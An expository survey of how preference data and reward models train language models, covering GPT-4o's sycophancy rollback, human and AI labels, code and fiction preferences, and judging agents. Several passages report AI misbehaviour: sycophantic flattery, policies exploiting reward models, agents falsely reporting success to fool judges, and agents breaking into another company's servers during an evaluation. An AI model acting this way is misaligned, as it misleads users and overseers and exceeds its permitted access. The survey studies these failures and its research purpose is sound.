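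In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on feedback from users. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began reversing it three days later.

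The GPT‑4o update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a new reward signal and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It did not separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

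OpenAI's usual evaluations had looked good before the release, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. The company released the model because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision. Such trials used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the same kind of rating had served as a reward in training. A model that had learned to gain approval by flattering users would therefore have tended to do well in the trial too.

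Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a large change in behaviour. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the proportion of the starting model's responses that agree with it. Under the ideal policy for the RLHF objective, the proportion changes by

$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}}-m_{\text{correct}})}{p\,m_{\text{agree}}+(1-p)\,m_{\text{correct}}}$$

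Each m is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over one group of responses, either those that agree with the user or those that correct them. Training makes agreement more common whenever the agreeing group has the higher average. Suppose β is 0.5 and all agreeing responses score 0.5 higher than all correcting ones. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, the trained policy agrees 54% of the time. A starting rate of 1% rises only to 2.7%. The danger is therefore greatest on questions where the starting model already gives both kinds of response fairly often.

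The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief, or a challenge to a correct answer, to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts. As expected, best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on these prompts and less common on the others. The questions had known answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often reward models favour flattery in personal advice.

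Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the responses. A voter who believes a mistake in their own question will tend to prefer the response that repeats it, whereas a separate annotator might not believe it. If they are right, the stronger bias affects Arena votes, PRISM and thumbs data, as well as the comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, whose annotators wrote their own prompts.

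### Labels written by other models

A language model can also compare responses. In UltraFeedback (2023), a public dataset, GPT-4 rated four responses to each prompt. Wang, Lin and colleagues split each set of four into two pairs, which gave them about 100,000 pairs.

Lee and colleagues ran an early direct comparison of human and AI labels, using Google's PaLM 2 models. They gave the labelling model a prompt with two responses and asked it to explain which was better. They then recorded the probabilities it assigned to the answers "1" and "2". Because the order of the responses could influence the result, they repeated this with the order reversed and averaged the two results. A label might therefore be 60% to 40%, which reflects the model's uncertainty rather than how many people would disagree.

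The team trained one policy with human labels and another with AI labels on each of three tasks, and human evaluators judged the results:

| Task and measure | Starting model | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless responses | 64% | 76% | 88% |

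The differences on the first two tasks were not statistically significant, and the team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining the two kinds of label did not improve on human labels alone. All three tasks involve short texts that a judge can assess mostly by reading, so the results don't show whether the labelling model could have judged a long program or a report that depends on outside sources.

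More recent work suggests that some items still need a human judge, including those on which AI judges disagree. Jung and colleagues had two models grade mathematics responses and set aside 630 of 2,773 prompts because the models disagreed about which responses were correct. A developer could send such prompts to an expert, but this would miss cases where both models make the same mistake.

AI seems well suited to judging what a response contains. Jung and colleagues had three models decide whether responses about political disputes took a side. The models' majority verdict agreed with that of three people at 0.73, apparently measured by kappa. The three people agreed with one another at only 0.58, though majority verdicts have an advantage here because voting cancels out some individual errors. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o identified which response better expressed a given value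 with 80% to 91% accuracy.

Whether a grieving person would rather read a religious or a secular response depends on the person. The models' own responses express a narrow range of values, which is a reason to be cautious about using their preferences in place of people's.

AI labels may not remove the biases of human ones. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from rules or models, but a model that learned from human preferences may have picked up the same bias toward agreement. Style is also a problem. When Wang, Lin and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, their reward models' results changed substantially on both Arena votes and GPT-4 labels, but hardly changed on comparisons by trained annotators who followed written guidelines.

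## Tasks with checkable answers and tasks judged by taste

Programmers usually prefer one function to another because it works or will be easier to maintain, while readers may prefer one story to another only because they enjoyed it more. Preference data records both choices in the same form, and a reward model fits them with the same loss. For code and mathematics, a computer can check part of what people want, so developers must decide what to leave to preferences. Little in fiction can be checked this way, so it is a harder test of what a reward model can learn from preferences alone.

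### Rewards from tests and known answers

A program computes a verifiable reward for a mathematics problem by comparing the model's final answer with the known one. For code, it runs the function on test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The response usually earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and a longer explanation does not change the score. *StoryAlign* (2026), a paper on reward models for fiction, credits this kind of reward with much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. A pass is also hard to get by luck, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *EnGRICH*, whereas a judge who guesses between two responses is right half the time.

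A check covers only what its developers thought to test. A function can pass three tests and fail on a fourth input. A solution can also reach the right answer by bad reasoning, as when a student simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes.

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had annotators read solutions one step at a time and mark each step as right, wrong or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The team used about 800,000 of these labels to train a reward model that estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of those probabilities. Ten steps at 0.98 give a score of 0.82, but if one of them falls to 0.10, the score drops to 0.08. Out of many sampled solutions to each test problem, the one this model scored highest was correct for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a reward model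 trained only on whether final answers were right.

Step-level rewards did not become the standard way to train reasoning models. DeepSeek tried them while developing DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, and gave them up. It reported that steps are hard to define and to judge, and that a policy can learn to exploit a step-level reward model. Checking the final answer takes much less work. Step-level judgement is still used in more limited ways. *FunPRM* (2026) applies it to code by treating each function as a step, and Li and colleagues include a set of step-level mathematics comparisons in their training data.

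### What preferences add to a passing test

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of people's choices a program can account for. They used decisions that people had already made, such as whether maintainers of a software project accepted a proposed change, or which answer the questioner accepted on a mathematics forum. For each kind of decision they trained three predictors:

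- The first saw only the results of programs, such as whether tests passed.
- The second also saw scores that a language model gave for criteria written in words, such as whether a change had a single purpose.
- The third read the text itself and could learn anything in it that predicted the decision.

The team then took pairs of one preferred text and one other text, and counted how often each predictor ranked the preferred one higher. On the mathematics forum, checks of correctness did so at most 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Criteria written in words, such as a brief argument with no skipped steps, did so about 65% of the time. Questioners may still care about errors. Most posted answers may be correct, in which case the choice depends on other qualities. Jung and colleagues found a similar pattern in Arena votes, where both responses to a mathematics prompt were usually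 right.

For software changes, the most useful program checks were whether a change broke any previously passing test and whether it fixed any failing one. The most useful written criterion was whether a message explained what had changed and why. Even with both kinds of criteria, up to 28% of the predictable preference in software and up to 26% in mathematics could be captured only by the predictor that read the text.

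Developers can turn some of these further qualities into checks. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote programs to verify 30 common instructions about code, such as keeping lines under 79 characters or using a particular documentation format. A score combining these checks with tests of whether the code worked matched models' ratings from Arena votes on programming better than either did alone. However, adding five such instructions to a task reduced the proportion of working solutions by about 6% on average.

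Judgments of other code qualities depend on the programmer. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 73 experts compared about 3,000 pairs of Python snippets that differed in complexity, commenting, modularity or readability. Language models gave the same pairs more extreme ratings than the experts did. Models also often preferred one style when they were given a description of it and the opposite style when they were shown the code. AI labels for code style may therefore depend on how a developer presents the choice.

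### A reward model trained only on code preferences

Wang and colleagues trained a scalar reward model only on the code comparisons in HelpSteer3. It picked the correct solution in 65.5% of the code pairs in RM-Bench and 54.8% of the coding pairs in JudgeBench, two tests in which correctness alone determines the preferred answer. A reward model trained only on the science and mathematics comparisons scored higher on both, at 68.5% and 66.7%, with a little over half as many comparisons to train on. JudgeBench has just 42 coding pairs, so the difference there is five pairs.

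The code-only model scored 94.0% on RM-Bench's easy pairs, the highest result in the comparison. These pairs cover all the benchmark's subjects, and the better response in each is also longer or more heavily formatted. On the hard pairs, where the worse response is longer or more heavily formatted, the model scored 52.2%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the results on code were weak because the programmers had been told to weigh comments and style too. This is plausible, but the reward model may simply have learned to favour longer responses, as the programmers tended to do. That would also fit the collapse on hard pairs. No experiment separates the two explanations. The model could still judge correctness to some extent in mathematics, where its 83.9% on JudgeBench's pairs equalled the best result for any scalar model in the comparison.

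A small example shows how comments can outweigh a bug. Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Response A is bare but correct:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
    return (s[(n - 1) // 2] + s[n // 2]) / 2
```

Response B explains itself well but has a bug:

```python
def median(values):
    """Return the median of a non-empty list of numbers."""
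    # Sort a copy so that the caller's list does not change
    ordered = sorted(values)
    # The median is the element in the middle
    middle = len(ordered) // 2
    return ordered[middle]
```

B works for lists of odd length. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3 instead of 2.5.

An annotator who only reads the two functions may well choose B. If 70% of annotators do, the Bradley–Terry model puts B's score 0.85 above A's. A test that includes a list of even length gives A 1 and B 0. Now add a response C, with comments like B's and A's correct calculation, and suppose annotators like it exactly as much as B:

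| Response | Annotators' score | Test | Sum | Annotators' score added only after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bare, correct | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: commented, wrong | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| C: commented, correct | 0.85 | 1 | 1.85 | 1.85 |

B and C get the same score from the annotators, and A and C get the same result on the test. Both ways of combining the two measures rank C first. But under the simple sum A is only just ahead of B, and doubling the weight of the annotators' score would put B ahead of A, by 1.70 to 1.

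Adding the annotators' score only after a pass avoids that problem, but it depends on good tests. If the only test were the list 3, 1, 2, B would pass and beat A by 1.85 to 1. Also, if every sampled response fails, they all get 0 and GRPO has nothing to learn from.

### Votes from people who use the code

An annotator who ran both functions on a list of four numbers would probably notice the bug. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison site that runs the code for its visitors. They can try the resulting web page or game, edit the code, and then vote. Over five months in 2025, the team collected 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two turns in which the code had run.

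The team then asked 15 language models to predict these votes, choosing between A, B and a tie. Thirteen of them agreed with the voters more often when they also saw the output, such as logs or screenshots. Agreement for the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rose from 58.7% to 66.2% overall, and from 56.4% to 76.5% on requests for diagrams. The other two models got worse by about 8 and 10 points, apparently because they handled the extra material badly.

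The experiment shows that a judge does better when it sees what the voters saw. It can't show how much running the code changes people's own choices, because no comparable group voted from the code alone. Even when people run the code, their votes aren't a test of correctness, since many of the requests were for websites, games and visual art, where two working programs can differ mainly in how they look.

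*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes inside a code editor while developers did their own work. The editor showed two suggested completions, one above the other, and the developer voted by accepting one with a keystroke. In three months, 1,642 developers cast 11,604 votes. The resulting ranking of models correlated at 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking, but at no more than 0.10 with any of three automatically scored benchmarks. These correlations are rough because the ranking covered only ten models.

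Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks, since their users mostly wanted code that fitted into an existing file. Votes and tests may also measure different things. The median vote came seven seconds after the suggestions appeared, which is long enough to see whether a completion suits the surrounding code but hardly long enough to find a subtle bug. A low correlation could therefore mean that the benchmarks do not measure something developers need, or that developers accept code with faults they have not noticed.

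Preferences in the editor were fairly consistent across programming languages but differed sharply between tasks such as building a website and designing an algorithm. A dataset that covers many languages may therefore still cover too few kinds of programming.

### Preferences between stories

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built the *LitBench* dataset from a Reddit forum where people post short stories in answer to the same prompt. They kept stories with at least ten upvotes and paired stories whose upvote totals clearly differed. As in the Stanford data, the story with more upvotes had to be the one posted later. The longer story won in 65% of these pairs, so the team removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

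| Judge | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model trained on the stories | 78% |
| Language model trained on the stories to answer only "A" or "B" | 78% |
| The same, but trained to write its reasoning first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without training on the stories | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without training on the stories | 58% |

Careful data selection mattered more than quantity. Small reward models trained on much larger datasets reached only 65% without the timing rule and 70% without the length correction.

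Fein and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained on human stories could judge new ones written by AI. For each of 40 prompts, they generated 64 stories with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. Crowd workers preferred the story it rated best 57% of the time and the one it rated worst 41% of the time. This gap is modest for the two extremes of 64 stories. Either the reward model failed to capture much of what these readers wanted, or the stories were very similar.

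*Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses expert judgments instead of votes. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in eight genres, from fiction and poetry to advertising. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed those with serious errors. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the winner, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

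Four scalar reward models, one of them built for mathematics, averaged 52.7% on this benchmark, little better than guessing. Fourteen language models acting as judges without special training averaged 53.9%. Three generative reward models from one family averaged about 65%, and the best of them reached 81.8% in English.

Some of these figures may be unreliable. The English results for two of the scalar models are identical in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error, although the average without these results would still be only about 55%. The large swings between genres are based on very few texts. For example, one model's 18.2% on Chinese poetry appears to mean two correct choices out of eleven. The control for length also looks loose, since the lengths of the preferred English texts varied three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

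### Why general reward models struggle with taste

*Beyond Correctness* concludes that ordinary preference data mostly teaches reward models to detect errors. In most general datasets, the better response is often the one that is more accurate or follows the instructions more closely. A reward model trained on such data has little basis for choosing between two competent responses.

The results on LitBench support this explanation. A scalar reward model of the usual design did well there after training on stories, so its design was not the main obstacle. Li and colleagues tested six public reward models on the same benchmark and found accuracies between 57% and 70%. The same six scored between 53% and 59% on a second writing benchmark.

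Even the right training data has limits, because a vote total combines many readers' tastes. *SlopBench* (2026) cites a study by Garbacea and colleagues, who estimated a separate ranking of models for each of 115 voters on a comparison site. These personal rankings had an average correlation of 0.04 with the overall ranking. A different rating formula gave 0.43, so part of the apparent disagreement probably comes from estimating a ranking from one person's votes.

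A writer's own standards can also shift. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), researchers interviewed 21 writers who had compared passages without knowing which ones AI had written. When they learned that they had chosen an AI's text, some questioned their criteria for good writing, and many lost confidence in their ability to tell AI writing from human writing. A blind comparison records a response to the words alone, but some readers also care who wrote them and how.

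General reward models do better when the prompt states what the user wants. Fit to a request is easier to learn than taste because the prompt contains the standard. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) generated four responses in different styles to each of about 1,100 requests, then rewrote each request so that one style was clearly the right one. A request to define armed robbery, for example, could be rewritten to specify a lawyer or a group of teenagers as the audience. On writing tasks, the best scalar reward model chose the suitable response in 68% of pairs and picked it out from all four responses 45% of the time.

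Errors in a writing reward model become more serious once a policy trains on it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists flaws that the researchers penalised as they appeared during such training. They added one penalty at step 10 for characters who exchange solemn lines that contradict one another, giving an impression of depth. The second, added at step 25, was for stories that run well past 2,000 words with extra scenes and epilogues.

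### Whether written reasoning helps

Written reasoning seems to help reward models judge code, because a model can use it to trace what a function does with a particular input. When Wang and colleagues trained two reward models on all of HelpSteer3, the generative one, which writes out its reasoning, scored 75.0% on RM-Bench's code pairs and the scalar one scored 66.1%, although the two started from different language models.

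The evidence on whether reasoning helps models judge stories is mixed. On LitBench, adding reasoning lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%, while *Beyond Correctness* found generative reward models well ahead of scalar ones. The LitBench result is the better test of reasoning itself because its models learned from the same story pairs, whereas the reward models in *Beyond Correctness* also differed in their training data and starting models. Among that paper's untrained judges, those built to reason at length did no better than the others, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English. But the LitBench models learned to reason by imitating GPT-4.1's explanations, which may have been poor accounts of why readers liked a story.

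Putting a preference into words may also lose part of it. In Spangher and colleagues' study of upvotes on short stories, a predictor using written criteria ranked the preferred story higher 66.5% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a predictor that read the text. Guessing would score 50%, so the criteria captured 57% of the text-reading predictor's improvement over guessing. The team estimated that searching for more criteria would add almost nothing.

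When the two predictors ranked AI-written stories, the one that used written criteria favoured rising tension, payoff and dialogue, while the one that used the text itself favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. Some tastes can be described in writing, however. Written criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference for jokes on Reddit, and all of it for stories on expert "best of" lists.

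The quality of the reasoning matters too. If training rewards a generative reward model only for the right verdict, a lucky guess with a bad explanation earns as much as a sound judgement. Li and colleagues tried to correct this with 12,000 comparisons that came with critiques written by people. From these, a second model learned to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. It then checks each critique against the list and computes

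$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

where m is the number of points the critique covers correctly, u the number it misses and e the number it gets wrong. A critique with three points right, one missing and one wrong scores 0.67. This score adds to the reward only if the verdict is correct, just as the comments in the median example counted only after a pass.

On general tasks, the extra reward cut the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques from 26% to 17%, as judged by GPT-5.5. The gains on fiction were smaller. A Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters scored 67.0% on LitBench before training, 66.7% after training on verdicts alone and 69.6% with the full method. DPO, which needed no scoring of critiques, reached 69.3%. All these scores are well below the 78% that Fein and colleagues achieved by training on stories alone, even though Li and colleagues' data also included LitBench's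 training pairs.

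## Research with sources, long documents and agent work

An annotator can compare two short stories or two functions in a few minutes. Summaries of long documents, research reports and agents' final messages are also short enough to compare, but judging them requires going through much more material. Choosing between two summaries of a novel takes days, because the annotator first has to read the novel. A research report may rest on twenty web pages that the annotator has never seen, and an agent may click through hundreds of screens before it reports that a trip is booked.

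Between 2021 and 2024, OpenAI researchers tried three ways around this problem. They split a task into parts a person could judge, had the model supply evidence for its answers, and gave annotators criticism written by another model. Those models were far weaker than today's, and developers now use these ideas in different forms.

### Summarising a book in parts

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 models to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. The models could take in only 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words) at a time, so the team cut each book into short passages and had the models summarise each one. They then joined neighbouring summaries and had the models summarise those, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book. If each round shortened the text tenfold, three rounds would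 reduce 100,000 words to 100.

Annotators could judge each of these small summaries quickly. They compared two summaries of the same input and chose the better one, allowing for length. Their choices were used to train a reward model, as in ordinary RLHF. In the later rounds the input was a set of earlier summaries, so annotators didn't need to read the book itself. Wu and colleagues estimated that each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much if they had.

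For the final test, the team chose 40 popular books from 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries. The two readers agreed on which of two model summaries was better nearly 80% of the time. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but on average its summaries scored well below the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

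Splitting the book also hid some mistakes from the annotators. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the model reported a proposal of marriage. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. An annotator who sees only the passage has little reason to mark the summary down, and later summaries can repeat the error. Similarly, a clue in a mystery may be left out of a summary because it seems minor before the last chapter explains it.

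Current models can process a whole novel at once, so there is no longer a technical reason to split it up. Researchers still divide long tasks because the people judging them can't take in that much text at once.

### Answers that carry their evidence

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it to answer questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages. When it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer from the question and the quoted passages, which served as references.

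The team collected about 21,500 comparisons between answers, most of them with references attached. One question was why society treats certain words as "bad", and the model's answer cited a public radio programme. An annotator who knows nothing about the history of swearing can still check whether the programme supports the answer. Checking this is much easier than establishing the truth independently, and annotators are more likely to agree on the result.

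The best version used best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model chose among 64 answers. Evaluators preferred its answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time, and to those of a model trained only by imitation 68% of the time. With reinforcement learning alone, they preferred the answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time. One likely reason for the difference is that 64 attempts can visit many more pages, and the reward model can choose among them based on what each attempt found.

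Readers cannot tell from the references what the model left out. Nakano and colleagues warn that their method encourages a model to pick sources that annotators will find convincing, even if those sources misrepresent the evidence as a whole. The model also tended to accept a question's assumptions. For example, it answered that wishes could come true "by the power of thought" when a question suggested that they might.

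Assistants that search and cite sources are now common products. *Search Arena* shows how people vote on these assistants' answers when not instructed to check the sources. Over seven weeks in 2025, the site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models. Responses with more citations tended to win. To see whether the quality of the citations mattered, the team used a language model to compare each claim in about 800 conversations with the page it cited.

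Citations that supported the claim helped a response win pairwise comparisons, with a coefficient of 0.29 in a Bradley–Terry model. Irrelevant citations helped almost as much, with a coefficient of 0.27. For either type, a response that leads by one unit on the study's normalised scale has about a 57% chance of winning if the responses are otherwise equal. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

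These are correlations, and responses with many citations may have been more thorough in other ways. Even so, voters do not seem to have distinguished much between sources that support a claim and sources that only appear beside it. WebGPT's annotators had instructions to look for support from trustworthy sources, but visitors to a comparison site have little reason to open every link. A policy trained on such votes could learn to add citations whether or not they support its claims.

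### Critiques that help the annotator

A model can also point out flaws that an annotator might miss. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise short summaries about one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model pointed out that the setting was a video game. Annotators who saw such critiques found about 50% more flaws. However, the models sometimes seemed able to detect that a summary was flawed without being able to say what was wrong, and the study found no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models.

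In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they already knew about one serious bug, they could easily tell whether a critique had missed it.

One task was to write a function that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that files in folders with similar names, such as "/safedir2", could also pass this check.

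Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by contractors 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. They wrote fewer comments than CriticGPT and sometimes did not know the software library involved. CriticGPT reported more bugs that did not exist. Contractors who edited its critiques produced more complete reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT produced alone.

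The team also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. Where the critic reported a problem, a second annotator who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second annotators working without critiques. The critic had also selected which responses to review again, so the difference does not show how much reading a critique helps.

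McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a policy trained on these better judgements would write better code. They also used short pieces of code rather than the large projects that agents now work on. In later systems, a critic in the form of a generative reward model has often replaced the annotator.

Some projects still rely on human judgement without a model's help. In *OSWorld-Pro*, a study of agents that operate a computer, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) banned annotators from using language models and paired each one with a human reviewer instead. Reviewers struggled to give thorough feedback from reading an annotator's labels alone, so the team had them label the agent's work independently first.

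### Judging an agent's outcome, run and steps

If an assistant is asked to book a three-day trip to Lisbon, the outcome is whether the traveller has a valid booking within the budget. The run is everything the assistant did during the task, including buying any insurance without asking. A step is a single action, such as one click.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends scoring the outcome separately from how well the agent worked. An agent asked to book a hotel room may do everything right and still fail because the hotel's website is down. A single score would either reward the agent for effort that achieved nothing or penalise it for something outside its control.

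Programs can check some outcomes, but they often reject valid ones. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts judge 1,302 runs by web agents. The official checks accepted only 56% of the runs that the experts considered successful. A check might accept only one listing on a shopping site when another would suit the user equally well.

Language-model judges missed fewer successes but accepted more failures. When the most precise of 12 judges marked a run as successful, it was right only about 70% of the time. Two experts who judged the same subset of runs agreed 89% of the time. The models had much more trouble detecting side effects, which are unnecessary and possibly harmful actions by the agent. When one of the smaller judges flagged a side effect, it was right about 7% of the time.

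*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 newer judges on 1,019 runs across websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The labelling took about 800 hours. The annotators failed any run in which the agent had neither found nor verified its answer in the environment, even if the answer was correct.

On 284 hard runs, the best judge was less than 70% accurate and the average was 52%. Annotators had disagreed on most of these runs, so the figures do not describe ordinary work. The type of error is more worrying than the accuracy, because judges often accepted an agent's false claim that it had finished, and they relied more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots. If such a judge supplies the reward, a policy can earn it by falsely reporting success.

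Judges do better with ordinary runs and specific questions. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge assessed phone agents against a list of criteria for each task and agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of the criteria in 100 runs. *ParaAgent* (2026) uses a model's verdicts as a reward in reinforcement learning, and on 100 runs these verdicts matched human labels 89% of the time for quality, 83% for faithfulness and 81% for usefulness.

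Judging an agent only by its outcome gives no credit for partial progress, so an agent that fails at the ninth of ten stages gets the same zero as one that fails at the first. This kind of judgement can also miss cheating. Wang, Zhang and colleagues mention an OpenAI evaluation in which agents broke into another company's servers to get information that might help them do well.

In one study, people judged every step an agent took on 305 long tasks. The tasks were split into 2,814 subgoals that the agent had to complete in order. For each step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. Labeling one task took between 5 and 20 hours. The best model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost about 80 cents per task.

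| Judgement | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step pursues | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Whether the subgoal is possible | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The scores, out of 100, measure agreement with the annotators' labels and give "yes" and "no" equal weight. The model was nearly as good as a person at recognising finished work, but much worse at recognising when a subgoal was impossible. Annotators marked subgoals as impossible in 15.3% of cases, while the model did so in 5.1%. An agent rewarded by this judge might keep searching a menu for an option that isn't there.

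### Preferences between single actions

Two possible next clicks on one web page are much easier to compare than two whole runs. Comparing runs is slow, and the agents may be on different pages once their clicks differ. *Web-Shepherd* (2025) tests reward models on sets of five actions for the same page, one preferred and four rejected. It also measures the share of runs in which a reward model ranks the preferred action first at every step. This is hard to do, because a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get every step of a ten-step run right only about 35% of the time.

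*From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (2026) builds these preferences from successful demonstrations instead of having people compare actions. The method treats each demonstrated action as the preferred one and generates wrong actions involving other items on the page. A stronger model then filters the pairs and writes explanations for them. This is much cheaper than human comparison, but the demonstrated action isn't always the only good one.

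Rewarding an agent only for copying a demonstration has the same weakness. *PRO-CUA* (2026) instead uses a reward model to judge possible actions from a screenshot before the agent carries any of them out. GRPO then trains the agent to favour the actions judged acceptable. The paper argues that the reward model's mistakes do less harm in training than in best-of-N, because each update draws on many judgements, while a single mistake in best-of-N can decide the next click. This holds for random errors, but if the reward model always overrates the same kind of button, more training will reinforce the mistake.

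### An action scorer on unfamiliar websites

Biré, Santos and Yuan (2026), in *Best-of-Q*, score actions without using preferences at all. Their agent proposes three actions at each step, and a small network picks the one with the highest estimated value. The network learns from recorded runs that earn 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. In simplified form, the value it estimates is

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T} \times \text{success}\right]$$

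where s is the current situation, a the action, T the number of further steps and γ a discount of 0.99. An action that always leads to success ten steps later is worth 0.90, and one that does so half the time is worth 0.45. During training, the network moves its score for each action towards the discounted value of the situation that followed, so credit spreads backwards from successful endings.

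Unlike a reward model trained on human preferences, this network gives a high score to whatever tends to precede success, even if a person would find it strange or annoying. An unwanted purchase lowers the score only if it makes the task count as a failure.

The method raised the success rate of a small open model from 38.8% to 55.7% on 590 tasks across 15 websites, but the network had learned from runs on those same sites. A further experiment tested it on an unfamiliar one. The team trained a network on tasks from two other flight-booking sites and a cruise site, then used it on Google Flights:

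| Action scorer | Success on Google Flights |
|---|---|
| None | 26.2% |
| Trained on the other travel sites | 42.7% |
| Trained on Google Flights | 48.3% |

Training on the other sites gave about three-quarters of the gain from training on Google Flights. Each figure has a margin of error of about six points, so the true share could be quite different. The paper also gives exactly 42.7% for its main network on Google Flights, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. All the sites involve travel, so the result shows little about how the network would do on something like a hospital's records system.

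Changing the agent caused more trouble. The small model completed only 45.6% of the 590 tasks when the network was trained on a larger model's runs, compared with 55.7% when the network was trained on the small model's own runs. More encouragingly, *SEAgent* (2025) found that a reward model trained only on runs in the Chrome browser also judged runs in unfamiliar programs well.

### Where people still compare responses

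People still compare pairs of finished answers that cite sources, as on Search Arena, because the two can be shown side by side. In the main human-labelled studies of agents, people instead judge whether a run succeeded or a step made progress. Researchers use many of these labels to test automatic judges, which then supply training rewards on a far larger scale. Sun and colleagues, for instance, trained two reward models on about 100,000 judgements of agent runs without any new human labels.

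When the correct end state is known, a program can provide a verifiable reward. For other tasks, developers increasingly have a model grade the work against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The rubric can include a user's preferences. iPrefBench, for example, includes criteria for whether a phone agent did the task the way its particular user would want. A traveller could similarly specify no flights before eight in the morning. This works for preferences the traveller can state in advance, but many people discover what they want from a trip only when they see two itineraries.

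## Building one reward model for many kinds of task

A general assistant gets requests from every task family, so its developers need a reward for each. They can train one reward model on all their preference data, keep separate models for goals that conflict, or split each judgement into several scores or written criteria. None of these choices removes a limitation of the Bradley–Terry model, which determines how scores compare within one prompt but not between prompts.

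### What a score means on another prompt

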